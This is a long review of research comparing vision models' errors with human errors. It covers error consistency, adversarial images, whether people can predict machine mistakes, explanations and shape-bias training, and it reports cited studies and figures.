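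These low scores are limited evidence because people and the networks differed so much in accuracy. People got 77.5 percent of the textured pictures right on average, and ResNet-50 got 18 percent. That gap caps κ at about 0.12 for a person of average accuracy, so ResNet-50's 0.068 was more than half the maximum. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) also attributes the low consistency at least partly to the gap in accuracy. The networks did differ from people, mostly going by texture where people went by shape, but their low accuracy had already shown this and κ could add little. The agreement among networks is better evidence, because their accuracies were similar and did not force κ up or down.

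*Seeing eye-to-eye?* (van Dyck and Gruber, 2020) compared 65 people with three convolutional networks. All learned to tell apart seven kinds of monkeys, apes and lemurs, then classified pictures that the researchers had twisted or tinted. The people's errors and the networks' errors were independent. Here too, the accuracies were far apart. On the tinted pictures, people typically got 81 percent right and ResNet-50 got 24 percent.

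Networks trained on far more images have since closed much of the gap in accuracy. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2022) reports that, among 146 children tested on distorted pictures, even four- to six-year-olds did better than networks trained on the usual 1.3 million photographs. The best networks matched adults but still seemed to rely on different strategies, and some had trained on hundreds of millions of images or more.

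### Larger models, and what likeness costs

A 2021 follow-up by Geirhos and others tested 52 networks on 17 sets of altered images, typically with four to six people per set. Klein and colleagues later calculated the statistical uncertainty, which the original study had left out. People still agreed more with one another than with any network. The ranking of the networks was much less certain, because the margins of error of neighbouring networks overlapped. In a single comparison on 400 images, the 95 percent interval for κ is about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the whole difference between people and machines.

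Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, report scores for larger models on the same images:

| Compared with people | κ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Other people | 0.43 | 72% |
| ViT-22B | 0.26 | 80% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 78% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, given blurred images | 0.37 | 72% |

Researchers had turned Imagen, an image generator, into a classifier, and some of them thought its mistakes resembled people's because it had learned to produce images. Wolff and colleagues suspected the cause was that Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. When they blurred the pictures before giving them to OpenCLIP, an ordinary classifier, its κ rose above Imagen's without any retraining.

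Wolff and colleagues explain this by how the experiment was run. People saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, too briefly to pick up much fine detail, so the blur gives the network roughly the detail people saw. Part of the measured gap between people and machines therefore came from the short viewing time and would not necessarily apply to a driver, who can look for longer. They did not test longer viewing, partly because people then make too few mistakes, many of them from lapses of attention.

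The blur also lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy from 78 percent to 72, the same as people's. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable on this benchmark if a system is to make the same mistakes as people. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest κ any system could reach with these people is 0.674, and that it would have to be only 67 percent accurate to reach it. As accuracy approaches 100 percent, the highest possible κ falls to 0.

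This makes κ a poor target for anyone building a safe machine. If a person misreads 100 scenes in 10,000, and a machine misreads only 10, all of them among the person's 100, κ is only 0.18 even though every one of the machine's errors is human-like. The machine could raise its score by misreading more of the scenes that the person misreads. Builders who want to avoid errors that people don't make would do better to count those errors directly.

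Newer tests still find a gap, though its size depends on which people are used as the standard. On distortions designed for models trained on web images, *LAION-C* (2025) reports values between 0.15 and 0.45. *HumanVQA* (2026) tested 20 models that answer questions about pictures, and the best reached a κ of about 0.4 with the consensus of the human participants. In two of the viewing conditions, a single participant agreed with the others at 0.63 or 0.51, and a model at 0.4 would fall well short of that. When the pictures appeared briefly, a single participant's agreement was only 0.37 or 0.39, so the same model would look fully human.

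People also differ a lot from one another. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), ten people did a task on how the parts of a picture group together. The average κ between two people was 0.489, with a range from 0.150 for the least similar pair to 0.812 for the most similar. Some machines therefore probably resemble the average person more closely than some people resemble each other.

### Distortions on a human scale

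Averages over many distortions also hide differences in difficulty, since a "level 3" blur may be much harder to see through than a "level 3" loss of contrast. Xu and colleagues therefore placed every distortion on a scale of how difficult people find it. They used people's answers to 14 of the image sets from the 2021 study, with four people for each level of distortion.

Their score is the drop in people's accuracy, in units of the ordinary variation between people on undistorted images:

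Δ = (l_d − l_u) / s_u

Here l_d and l_u are average accuracies on distorted and undistorted images after a logit transformation, ln(a / (1 − a)), which stretches out differences near 100 percent, and s_u is the standard deviation on undistorted images. The undistorted average was 2.14, or about 89 percent accuracy, and s_u was 0.28. A distortion that reduced people's accuracy to 70 percent, a logit of 0.85, would score about −4.6.

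Xu and colleagues then used a statistical clustering method to sort the scores into four groups, which they call regimes. In the reference regime, people do about as well as on clean images. The near regime covers moderate difficulty, and the far regime covers severe difficulty. In the extreme regime, people can only guess, so their errors have no pattern for a machine to match, and Xu and colleagues left this regime out of the comparison with machines.

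Under moderate distortion, people tended to fail on the same images and often gave the same wrong answer. Xu and colleagues suggest that this level of distortion can make an object look like a particular other thing. Under severe distortion, errors varied more from person to person. Low contrast was an exception. People agreed closely on which faint images they could not recognise but agreed little on what to call them, so one score isn't enough to measure whether they make the same mistakes.

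The study covered 31 models from three families:

- Convolutional networks were closer to people than vision transformers were under moderate distortion. Under severe distortion they came last, and their κ fell almost to zero on blurred and noisy images.
- Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate every patch to every other, came last under moderate distortion, although they were often more accurate than convolutional networks on clean images. Under severe distortion they did about as well as the vision-language models.
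- Vision-language models, here versions of CLIP and BLIP, were near the top in both regimes.

A single average would have hidden the reversal between the first two families. An engineer who compared error patterns only in light haze might pick the convolutional network, even though it would be the less human-like choice in thick fog. Xu and colleagues speculate that training on language steers vision-language models towards human-like confusions. However, they can't separate that effect from the effects of training in general, and the families differ in both training data and design.

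The conclusion that no model approached the level of agreement between people is best supported for error consistency, where pairs of people scored higher than almost every model. On misclassification agreement, several models came close to people under moderate distortion. When one of these models and a person both misclassified a moderately distorted image, they often made the same wrong guess, but they failed on different images more often than two people would.

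The models' accuracy also varied more across types of distortion than people's did. Two images that look equally hard to a person may therefore differ greatly in difficulty for a machine.

### Hard for whom?

Liu and colleagues trained thirteen classifiers to sort small photographs into ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck, and compared them with three sets of human labels for 10,000 test images. The classifiers were 84.5 to 90 percent accurate and the people about 82 percent. The classifiers made much the same mistakes as one another. When the researchers balanced the images so that unrelated observers would match half the time, the classifiers matched one another on 59 to 100 percent of images but matched people on only 46 to 49 percent. The classifiers still made similar mistakes when they were trained on different annotators' labels or had different network designs.

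Liu and colleagues then ranked the images by how confident the machines were. The machines' accuracy rose steeply with their confidence (a slope of 1.00), while people's accuracy hardly changed (a slope of 0.11). On the images where the machines were least confident, people were more accurate than the machines. When the researchers instead ranked the images by how long people took over them, or by how much people disagreed about them, both people and machines did worse on the images that people found hard.

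Someone who expects a machine to misread a murky, ambiguous picture will often be right. But the machine will also misread some pictures that look easy to people, and people can't predict those mistakes from their own sense of difficulty.

The human labels came from a collection that researchers use to study labelling mistakes, and some of those mistakes may be careless clicks, which there is no reason to expect a machine to repeat. Such clicks would make people and machines look less alike than they are. Liu and colleagues also caution that their findings may not apply to other images or models.

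### Illusions

Optical illusions are a more direct test, because psychologists already know how people get them wrong. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which networks trained only to recognise objects responded to illusions of brightness and size much as people do. This may be because brains and networks both have to pick out the informative parts of an image, such as edges, and exaggerating contrast helps them do this. A shared illusion can even be useful, as when one helps radiologists by making the border between two similar tissues look sharper than it is.

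Other illusions affect only machines. Yang and colleagues give adversarial examples as one kind, such as an altered photograph of two bears that a captioning model described as two sheep. Another is hallucination, in which a vision-language model confidently describes something that isn't in the picture.

Pictures that resemble a famous illusion but contain no trick are the most revealing cases. One is based on a classic figure in which two equal arcs look unequal, but in this version one arc really is longer. People see this easily. GPT-4o treated the picture as a genuine illusion. It and another model made this kind of mistake on about half of such pictures, while earlier models had failed on nearly all of them. The models did worse when the question began by calling the picture an illusion, which suggests that they were partly recalling what people usually say about such figures. A model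 that does this could answer correctly on every famous illusion, so a test that used only those would not expose the problem.

### From likeness to prediction

Xu and colleagues write that a model with human-like errors is more predictable. They did not test this, and none of the experiments above asked people to predict a machine's mistakes. The scores compare two sets of answers that have already been given.

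Even a machine as human-like as another person would often surprise someone who predicted its mistakes from their own eyesight. If two observers are each 90 percent accurate and have a κ of 0.43, the average between people in the table above, about 49 of every 100 errors the second observer makes are on images the first also misreads. The first reads the other 51 correctly. People still live with one another's mistakes fairly well, probably because they notice that a road is dark or that a driver is tired, without working out which objects the driver will misread. A score based on individual images doesn't measure that kind of knowledge.

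Error consistency also doesn't measure whether people have learned to expect a machine's strange errors. Suppose a car's vision system fails on 100 images in 1,000, all of them taken in tunnels, and a driver fails on 100 different images. Their κ is −0.11, but a driver who knows about the tunnels can foresee all of the car's mistakes.

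## Whether people can tell when a vision system will be wrong

To find out how often people learn where a machine fails, as the driver did with the tunnels, researchers have to ask them to predict what it will do. In the most direct test, a person sees the input but not the machine's output, and says whether the machine will be right. Few vision experiments use this test. Others ask people to guess which label a machine gave, or to describe the mistakes it tends to make. How well people seem to understand a machine depends a good deal on which of these questions they are asked.

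### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often guess a machine's answer to an adversarial example, even though such examples are designed to get an answer that no person would give. They told participants about a machine that names what is in a picture and sometimes "gives surprising answers", then showed them pictures that had produced such answers and asked them to guess what the machine had called them. Seven of the eight online experiments recruited 200 people each, and the other recruited 400.

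The first experiments used 48 abstract patterns that AlexNet had labelled as familiar objects. One was a round golden blob that it called a bagel. When participants chose between AlexNet's label and a label from another pattern, they picked AlexNet's 74 percent of the time (guessing would give 50 percent). Most participants still did better than chance when the alternative was AlexNet's second choice, which for the blob was "pretzel". Other experiments used coloured static, handwritten digits with some altered pixels, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of objects covered in a misleading texture.

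Zhou and Firestone gave most of their results as the share of participants who agreed with the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, went back to the same data and calculated how often the average participant agreed:

| Pictures and task | Options | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
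|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, machine's label or a random one | 2 | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Patterns, machine's first or second choice | 2 | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Patterns, guess the machine's label | 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Patterns, simply name the picture | 48 | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Coloured static | 8 | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 9 | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with noise in a corner | 2 | 87% | 73% | 50% |
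| Objects with a misleading texture | 2 | 83% | 60% | 50% |

The two measures differ most with 48 labels. Someone guessing blindly would match the machine on about one pattern in 48, so two matches were enough to count as above chance. A participant with two matches therefore counted as much as one with 48. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45 percent of blindfolded participants would have counted as agreeing with the machine. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched it on half of the patterns or more.

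Both sets of figures are correct. The share of participants shows that nearly everyone saw some resemblance between the patterns and their labels. The average matters more to anyone who has to rely on the prediction, because it measures how often that resemblance led people to the right label. Agreement varied widely between patterns. A few looked like their labels, such as one that AlexNet called a chain-link fence, but on 21 of the 48 patterns agreement was at or below chance.

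Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were mostly ruling out labels that obviously didn't fit. They showed 200 new participants ten of the patterns with four labels for each, so guessing would match the network's label 25 percent of the time. People chose the network's label 49.8 percent of the time when the three alternatives were random, and 28.5 percent when the alternatives shared some visible feature with the pattern. In the second case, the alternatives for a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp.

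The researchers picked these alternatives by eye to make the task hard, so some drop was inevitable. But the network had chosen "volcano" from 1,000 labels with more than 99 percent confidence. A person who knew how the network would classify the curve would have chosen "volcano" whatever the alternatives were.

The result also depended on which pictures the experimenters used. The network put several different patterns in each category with equal confidence. When Dujmović and colleagues used the patterns that people had rated least like their category, agreement between people and the network fell below chance. They also generated their own static, and participants did no better than chance on any single image. Patterns that fooled nearly every network were no easier for people to match to the networks' labels. Two networks gave such a pattern the same label more than 90 percent of the time,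 while a network and a person choosing among plausible labels agreed only about 10 percent of the time.

### Naming an error and foreseeing one

The machine's label is easier to pick from a short list. Suppose that a participant either knows the label or guesses at random. A participant who picks the right label from two options 74 percent of the time then knows it for about 48 percent of the patterns, while one who picks it from 48 options 10 percent of the time knows it for only about 8 percent. Both experiments used the same patterns, so most of the apparent knowledge in the first came from having only one wrong label to reject.

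Zhou and Firestone acknowledge that people probably couldn't name the machine's answer without some idea of the options, but they point out that the network also chooses from a fixed list. This is a fair reply when comparing human and machine vision, but it helps less in finding out whether a supervisor can predict an error, because nobody gives a supervisor a list that includes the machine's answer.

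Participants also knew beforehand that the machine's answers were surprising. Every picture in the experiments had fooled a machine, so participants never had to decide whether it would fail. Someone could match all 48 labels and still be unable to pick out one altered picture among a hundred ordinary ones. A driver first needs to know whether the car is about to misread a sign, because he can then slow down even if he doesn't know what it will read instead.

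Guessing the system's label might help once somebody has noticed that a picture looks odd. Zhou and Firestone give the example of strange marks on a speed-limit sign, which can be misread in only a few ways. A passenger who saw the marks might work out that the car would read 45 as 75. Practice may help too, since participants in the experiment with static improved over its eight trials.

Some alterations are too small for people to notice. In a well-known example, thousands of tiny changes make a network call a panda a gibbon, and Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the image. They argue that such images matter less on the road, because turning or resizing the picture a little usually restores the right answer. An attack that still works through a real camera will more often have a visible pattern, and they conjecture that people will tend to see its resemblance to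 the network's wrong label. But Dujmović and colleagues' results with patterns that fool many networks give reason to doubt that people will do this well, at least when the alternative labels are plausible.

### Altered images that sway people too

Researchers have also studied whether adversarial examples affect people's perception. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered pictures of cats so that ten networks would classify them as dogs, and vice versa. They did the same with spiders and snakes, and with broccoli and cabbage. Each picture appeared for 63 to 71 milliseconds, and 38 people chose between the two names.

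People made more mistakes on these pictures than on pictures with the same alteration flipped upside down. The flipped version added as much noise but hardly affected the networks, so noise alone doesn't explain the difference. In another condition, participants had to choose between two wrong names, such as "cat" and "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane that the researchers had altered towards "dog". They chose the name that the alteration favoured more often than chance. With unlimited time, however, people generally identified the altered pictures correctly.

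Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and made the alterations much smaller. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph, such as an omelette altered so that networks would take it for a cat and the same omelette altered towards a truck, and said which looked more like a cat. The smallest alteration changed no pixel by more than 2 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. At that level, people chose the version that networks would call a cat 52 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean the alteration had no effect. A network that had not been used to make the images chose it 85.3 percent of the time.

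The effect was small but reliable, and it grew with larger alterations. It shows that people and networks respond to some of the same faint patterns in images, but it does not help people foresee the machine's errors. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary and still saw the original object clearly. A supervisor looking at the omelette would therefore have no reason to suspect that a machine was about to call it a cat.

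### Predicting ordinary mistakes

*Won't you see my neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to testing directly whether people can predict a vision system's mistakes. Its classifier sorted photographs into those about baseball and those about something else, usually another sport. For each picture, 149 people gave their own answer, predicted the classifier's, and then saw the classifier's actual answer. The pictures came in three blocks of 20, and the classifier was right on 14 in each block, so a participant who always expected it to be right would score 14 in each block.

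Half of the experiment tested whether people could learn from feedback alone. In the second and third blocks of the other half, participants also saw the four photographs that the classifier's internal features placed closest to the one in question. If the photographs closest to a football picture showed baseball, the classifier might well label it baseball.

| Correct predictions out of 20 | First block | Second block | Third block |
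|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback only | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Feedback, with similar pictures from the second block | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |
| Always expecting the classifier to be right | 14 | 14 | 14 |

People given only feedback never reached an average of 14, even though they had seen the classifier make a dozen errors by the end of the second block. Those shown similar pictures ended up just above 14. The similar pictures helped when most of them belonged to the class that the classifier was about to choose, and misled people otherwise.

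A score below 14 doesn't prove that people had no idea when the classifier would fail. Suppose someone foresaw three of its six errors but wrongly expected failure on 4.2 of the 14 pictures it got right. His score would be 12.8, the average of the feedback-only group in the last block, even though he expected failure on half of the errors and only 30 percent of the successes. A supervisor with hunches like these would find more errors by checking the pictures he suspected than by checking the same number at random. The published averages don't show how many errors people foresaw, so we can't tell from them whether the participants had such hunches.

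On the other hand, the test made errors unusually common. The classifier was more than 90 percent accurate on its full collection, but the researchers picked pictures on which it was right only 70 percent of the time. If it erred on one picture in ten, a person who always expected it to be right would score 18 out of 20, and people would see fewer errors to learn from. The researchers also chose pictures that often had neighbours of the other class, so the benefit of similar pictures might differ for a normal selection.

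The similar pictures also made people worse at labelling the photographs themselves. In the first block, before the similar pictures appeared, people in that group labelled 98.9 percent of the photographs correctly. Afterwards they got 92.4 percent right in one block and 93.4 percent in the next, while the other group stayed at about 98 percent. On one photograph, only 56 percent of them gave the right answer, compared with 99 percent of the other group. Information about how a machine groups pictures can apparently change how people see them. A supervisor given this help might choose better moments to check the machine but recognise fewer of its errors when he did.

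The participants' comments suggest how the better predictors made their judgments. One first expected the classifier to rely on bats and gloves, then decided that the field and the players' uniforms mattered more. People who predicted badly struggled to find any pattern, and one wrote that only "my confusion" had changed. In an earlier experiment by the same research group, people also showed no improvement over several trials and tended to assume that the classifier saw as they did.

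### Knowing what kind of mistake a system makes

It may be easier to learn a system's general tendencies than to predict its answer on each picture. One good test of this uses Stall Catchers, an online game whose players help with Alzheimer's research by watching videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and marking each vessel as flowing or stalled. Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, gave 58 players a simulated assistant that recommended an answer and was right 75 percent of the time.

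The assistant made ten errors in every 40 videos, but the researchers varied which kind of vessel it got wrong. For one group of players, the errors were split evenly between stalled and flowing vessels. For a second group, nine of the ten were on stalled vessels, and for a third, nine were on flowing ones. Players worked through 40 videos with the assistant, seeing the correct answer each time, and then another 40 without the answers.

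Afterwards, 72 percent of the players disagreed or were unsure when asked whether they knew what types of errors the assistant was making. In two groups, the assistant made more errors on one kind of vessel. Only 9 of the 33 players who answered in those groups picked the right kind, and 21 thought that the errors were evenly split. The groups were small, but the pattern was very simple, and the players had seen ten errors with the correct answer beside them.

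Players could catch some of the errors without knowing the pattern. They rejected the wrong advice more often when most of the errors were on flowing vessels, which they were good at recognising themselves. But they looked at every video, which a supervisor often can't do.

Stall Catchers players had one session, and people may need longer to learn when a system will be wrong. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tracked how beliefs change with feedback, though they used language models answering trivia questions instead of a vision system. Their 203 participants answered 16 sets of 12 questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of either an AI system or another person, and two thirds of them then saw the true scores.

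People who got no feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12 on average, and another person to beat them by 0.8. With feedback, people adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that, but they hadn't reached the true figures even after 16 sets. They still rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 questions higher than equally accurate human partners.

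Kelly and colleagues analysed these estimates with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats a score as depending on the difference between a person's ability and the difficulty of the questions:

score = f(ability − difficulty)

A teacher would use the model to infer students' ability and the difficulty of questions from real scores. Kelly and colleagues applied it to the scores that participants expected the AI to get, to infer how able they thought the AI was and how hard they thought it found each set. A version of the model with a separate ability for each topic fitted better than one with a single ability, so people noticed that the AI had strengths and weaknesses.

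However, participants' estimates for each topic stayed too close to the AI's overall average. They expected an AI that was good at one topic to be good at the others, much more than they expected this of a person, although performance varied between topics by a similar amount for both. A driver who thinks of his car this way would have a fair idea of how often it goes wrong overall, but would trust it too much in its worst conditions and too little in its best.

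### Errors that follow a simple rule

People can learn a machine's errors better when the errors follow a rule they can put into words. In *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this in an artificial setting, where people decided whether products were defective with the help of an AI adviser whose error boundary the researchers controlled. According to Kelly and colleagues, people formed a picture of the adviser's behaviour, but that picture was weaker when the error boundary was more complex and more random.

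If a system's errors follow a complex rule, people take longer to learn to predict them. If the errors are partly random, people can't learn to predict all of them, however much experience they have. For example, if a car fails on a random half of foggy trips, even a driver who knows this has to take over on all of them, including the half on which the car would not have failed.

A trained vision network's errors can look random even when they follow a rule, as with the metal token on the X-rays. Glasgow and colleagues' classifier represented each photograph as 4,096 numbers that people can't interpret. The artificial setting therefore shows what people can learn under good conditions, and the baseball experiment is closer to using a real classifier.

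A software update can make this knowledge obsolete, as Amershi and colleagues warned. Bansal and colleagues found that an update which makes the machine more accurate can still make the person and the machine perform worse together. They proposed a compatibility score to measure the danger:

C = (inputs that both the old and the new version get right) / (inputs that the old version got right)

A score of 1 means that the new version is right on every input the old version got right. Each error on one of those inputs lowers the score.

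Suppose the old version of a system is right on 900 of 1,000 inputs, and its user has learned exactly which 100 it gets wrong. He handles those himself, correctly, so there are no errors in the final results. Update A is right on 940 inputs, but 45 of its 60 errors are on inputs that the old version got right. Its compatibility, the share of the old version's correct answers that it also gets right, is 855/900, or 0.95. Update B is right on only 930 inputs, but all 70 of its errors are among the old 100, so its compatibility is 1. If the user keeps handling only the same 100 inputs himself, he misses 45 errors with update A and none with update B.

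Update A is better, however, for a user who has learned nothing and accepts every output, because he lets through 60 errors with A and 70 with update B. Compatibility therefore matters most when people have learned an error boundary, as a driver might after months in the same car. The Stall Catchers players had so little idea of their assistant's mistakes that an incompatible update would have invalidated little of what they knew.

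The score also doesn't measure how long a user takes to relearn the system's errors. After update A, he could in principle study the new version until he knew its 60 errors, and he would then have fewer inputs to handle himself than before. Relearning is more worthwhile if updates come once a year than if they come every month.

### Whether explanations help

If people can't find the rule behind a machine's errors, the machine might be able to tell them. Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Illusion of Competence*, using systems that answer questions about pictures and explain their answers in words. They gave the systems some pictures in colour and others in shades of grey. The 160 participants always saw the pictures in colour and didn't know that the systems sometimes saw them in grey. Half saw only the systems' answers, and half also saw the explanations. The researchers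 kept only questions that a system had answered correctly in colour and wrongly in grey, so that the missing colour was the likely cause of the errors.

The researchers hoped that the explanations would expose the problem. Instead, people who saw them rated the systems higher on every ability, including colour recognition. Every answer that people judged on the grey pictures was wrong. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating for colour recognition on these pictures was between 1.7 and 1.8 without explanations, depending on the system and the set of pictures, and between 1.9 and 2.4 with them.

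For example, a system that had only the grey version of a picture was asked what season it showed. It answered "fall" and explained that the trees were green and the grass was dry, though it could not have seen any green. Such systems learn to produce explanations that resemble human ones, and trees are usually green, so the explanation sounded as if it came from a system with colour vision.

The ratings were still low, so the explanations did not convince people that the systems saw colour well. The experiment also made it hard to learn about any one system, because each participant saw a mixture of systems and of colour and grey pictures. Participants also rated the systems' abilities rather than predicting the next error. Even so, the result is discouraging, because an inability to see colour is a much simpler fault than most.

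Explanations can also highlight the parts of a picture that influenced the answer. Sieker and colleagues cite a large study by Sunnie Kim and others in which visual explanations did not enable people to tell a model's correct predictions from its incorrect ones. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, had 1,150 people try to predict a model's answers using such highlights. The highlights helped much more on some of the three tasks than on others.

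Glasgow and colleagues' similar pictures are also a kind of explanation, and they did improve predictions. One likely reason is that they came directly from the features the classifier used to decide, whereas a fluent sentence about green trees may have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. But a faithful explanation can still leave people with a lot to work out. Even with the pictures, participants did only slightly better than someone who always trusted the classifier.

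### Expecting machines to find the same things hard

Without a rule or a useful explanation, people may rely on their own sense of what is difficult. The evidence on this comes from text classifiers and general AI tools, not vision systems, so it can only suggest how people might judge a car or a medical scanner.

Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, showed 225 people the output of a made-up classifier that sorted shoppers' wishes into those about laptops and those about jackets. A wish for lots of pockets and a hood is easy to sort, while a wish for a cheap new one could be about either. Three versions were each 73 percent accurate, but one made its mistakes on easy sentences, one on difficult sentences and one on impossible sentences. People judged the classifier to be less accurate when its mistakes were on easier sentences. This may be weak evidence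 of what they expect from machines, because a mistake on an ambiguous sentence is also harder to notice.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Raux and Dreyfuss found a similar effect. People thought an AI less accurate after seeing it fail on an easy task than after seeing it fail on a hard one. This would be expected if people assume that tasks hard for humans are also hard for machines, which can mislead them about an AI that fails at something simple and does well at something hard.

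Kelly and colleagues' trivia experiment suggests that this projection has limits. They tested whether people assumed that their partner found the same question sets hard that they did. A model with this assumption predicted people's estimates better than one without it when the partner was human, but slightly worse when the partner was an AI. When people thought they had done badly on a set, they lowered their expectations of a human partner but hardly changed those of an AI. Perhaps they start by believing that an AI is good at everything and reconsider only when they see it fail at something easy.

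Anthis and colleagues measured what people do after seeing such failures. In their experiment, published in April 2026, 577 Americans watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from simple chains of three boxes to larger ones with a fork. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the easiest diagrams or on the hardest. Participants then said how much they would pay to use it on a new diagram, knowing that a success would earn them 50 cents.

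More errors lowered the average offer, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. People offered 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, which was not a significant difference. The standard error of the difference was about one cent, so the true effect could be as large as three cents, about as much as two additional errors lowered the offer. The experiment therefore rules out a strong aversion to failures on easy tasks in this setting, but not a moderate one.

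Anthis and colleagues suggest that how much people rely on a tool depends partly on whether its failures match what they expected and how clearly they can see where it fails. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, yet people find it easy to use. In their experiment, a tool that failed on the simplest diagrams followed as regular a pattern as one that failed on the most complex. The diagrams also came roughly in order of difficulty, which made either pattern easy to spot. Photographs that a vision system misreads rarely come in such an order, and the people watching it may not know how to sort them to find a pattern.

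## Training vision systems to see more as people do

If people can't learn where a vision system fails, engineers can try to make it fail where people would expect. They might alter the images a network learns from, train it to withstand small changes to images, reward it for matching people's judgments of which things are similar, or correct its answers afterwards. All of these methods change which errors a system makes, but most of the experiments didn't measure whether people could predict those errors any better.

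### Shape against texture

A network that takes a cat with an elephant's skin for an elephant is going by texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, measured this habit with the cue-conflict test, which uses pictures of objects with borrowed textures. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow the shape, leaving out those that match neither the shape nor the texture:

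shape bias = shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions)

People had a shape bias of 95.9 percent. ResNet-50's was 22.1 percent, and three other networks scored between 17 and 43 percent.

The researchers suspected that networks relied on texture because of the pictures they were trained on. Most image classifiers learn from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, and a network can label many of these correctly from small patches alone. So the researchers repainted every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting and trained a ResNet-50 on the results, with the original labels. The new texture had nothing to do with the label, so the network had to learn from shape. To check that small patches were no longer enough, they also trained a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Its top five guesses included the right label for 70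 percent of ordinary photographs but only 10 percent of repainted ones.

Training on repainted photographs raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 81 percent. It also made the network more accurate on images with almost every distortion the researchers tried, though not blur. But the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1 to 60.2 percent. A second network, trained on both kinds of photograph and then again on ordinary ones, reached 76.7 percent, slightly more than the original. The 81 percent shape bias is for the network trained only on repainted photographs, so this experiment doesn't show that one network can have both that shape bias and high accuracy on ordinary photographs.

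A newer method, described in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025), gets closer to that by imitating how eyesight develops from birth to age 25. The networks received the usual labels, but the photographs were blurred, faint and washed-out at first and became clearer as training went on. With ordinary training on 1.5 million photographs, ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 34 percent and an accuracy of 63.0 percent. One version of the new schedule raised shape bias to 70 percent and accuracy to 65.0 percent. An intermediate version reached a shape bias of 83 percent but lost 4.3 points of accuracy, and a version tuned for shape reached 90 percent, which is within the human range. Most of the effect came from gradually increasing the contrast. In a separate comparison, that change alone gave a shape bias of 73 percent,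 while gradually reducing blur alone gave 41 percent.

Shape bias has also risen in models that nobody trained for it. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, tested image generators, including Imagen and Parti. To classify a picture with Imagen, they added noise to it, had the model reconstruct it once for each possible label, and chose the label whose reconstruction came closest to the original. They compared the generators with ordinary classifiers on the same altered images that researchers use to compute κ, the error-consistency score:

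| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, with 80 wordings of each label | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, trained and tested on noisy images | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |

Models with a higher shape bias did not reliably make more human-like mistakes. Parti relied on shape far more often than CLIP but shared fewer of people's errors. Noise nearly quadrupled ResNet-50's shape bias while making it less accurate and its errors slightly less like people's. The score is also easy to change. With one wording of each label instead of 80, CLIP's shape bias was 80 percent. The blur that brought OpenCLIP's errors closer to people's in the tests by Wolff and colleagues also raised its shape bias from 60 to 96 percent. *Can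 We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports shape biases of 52.9 to 73.8 percent for models that answer questions about pictures.

One problem with shape bias is that it is a ratio, so it can go up because a model has become worse at textures, even if it is no better at shapes. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a model that recognises 8 percent of the shapes and 2 percent of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 percent and 20 percent. Many of the test images are also hard for people. When Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to name the shape or the texture in such images, the participants agreed fairly well about the shapes (0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly about the textures (0.29).

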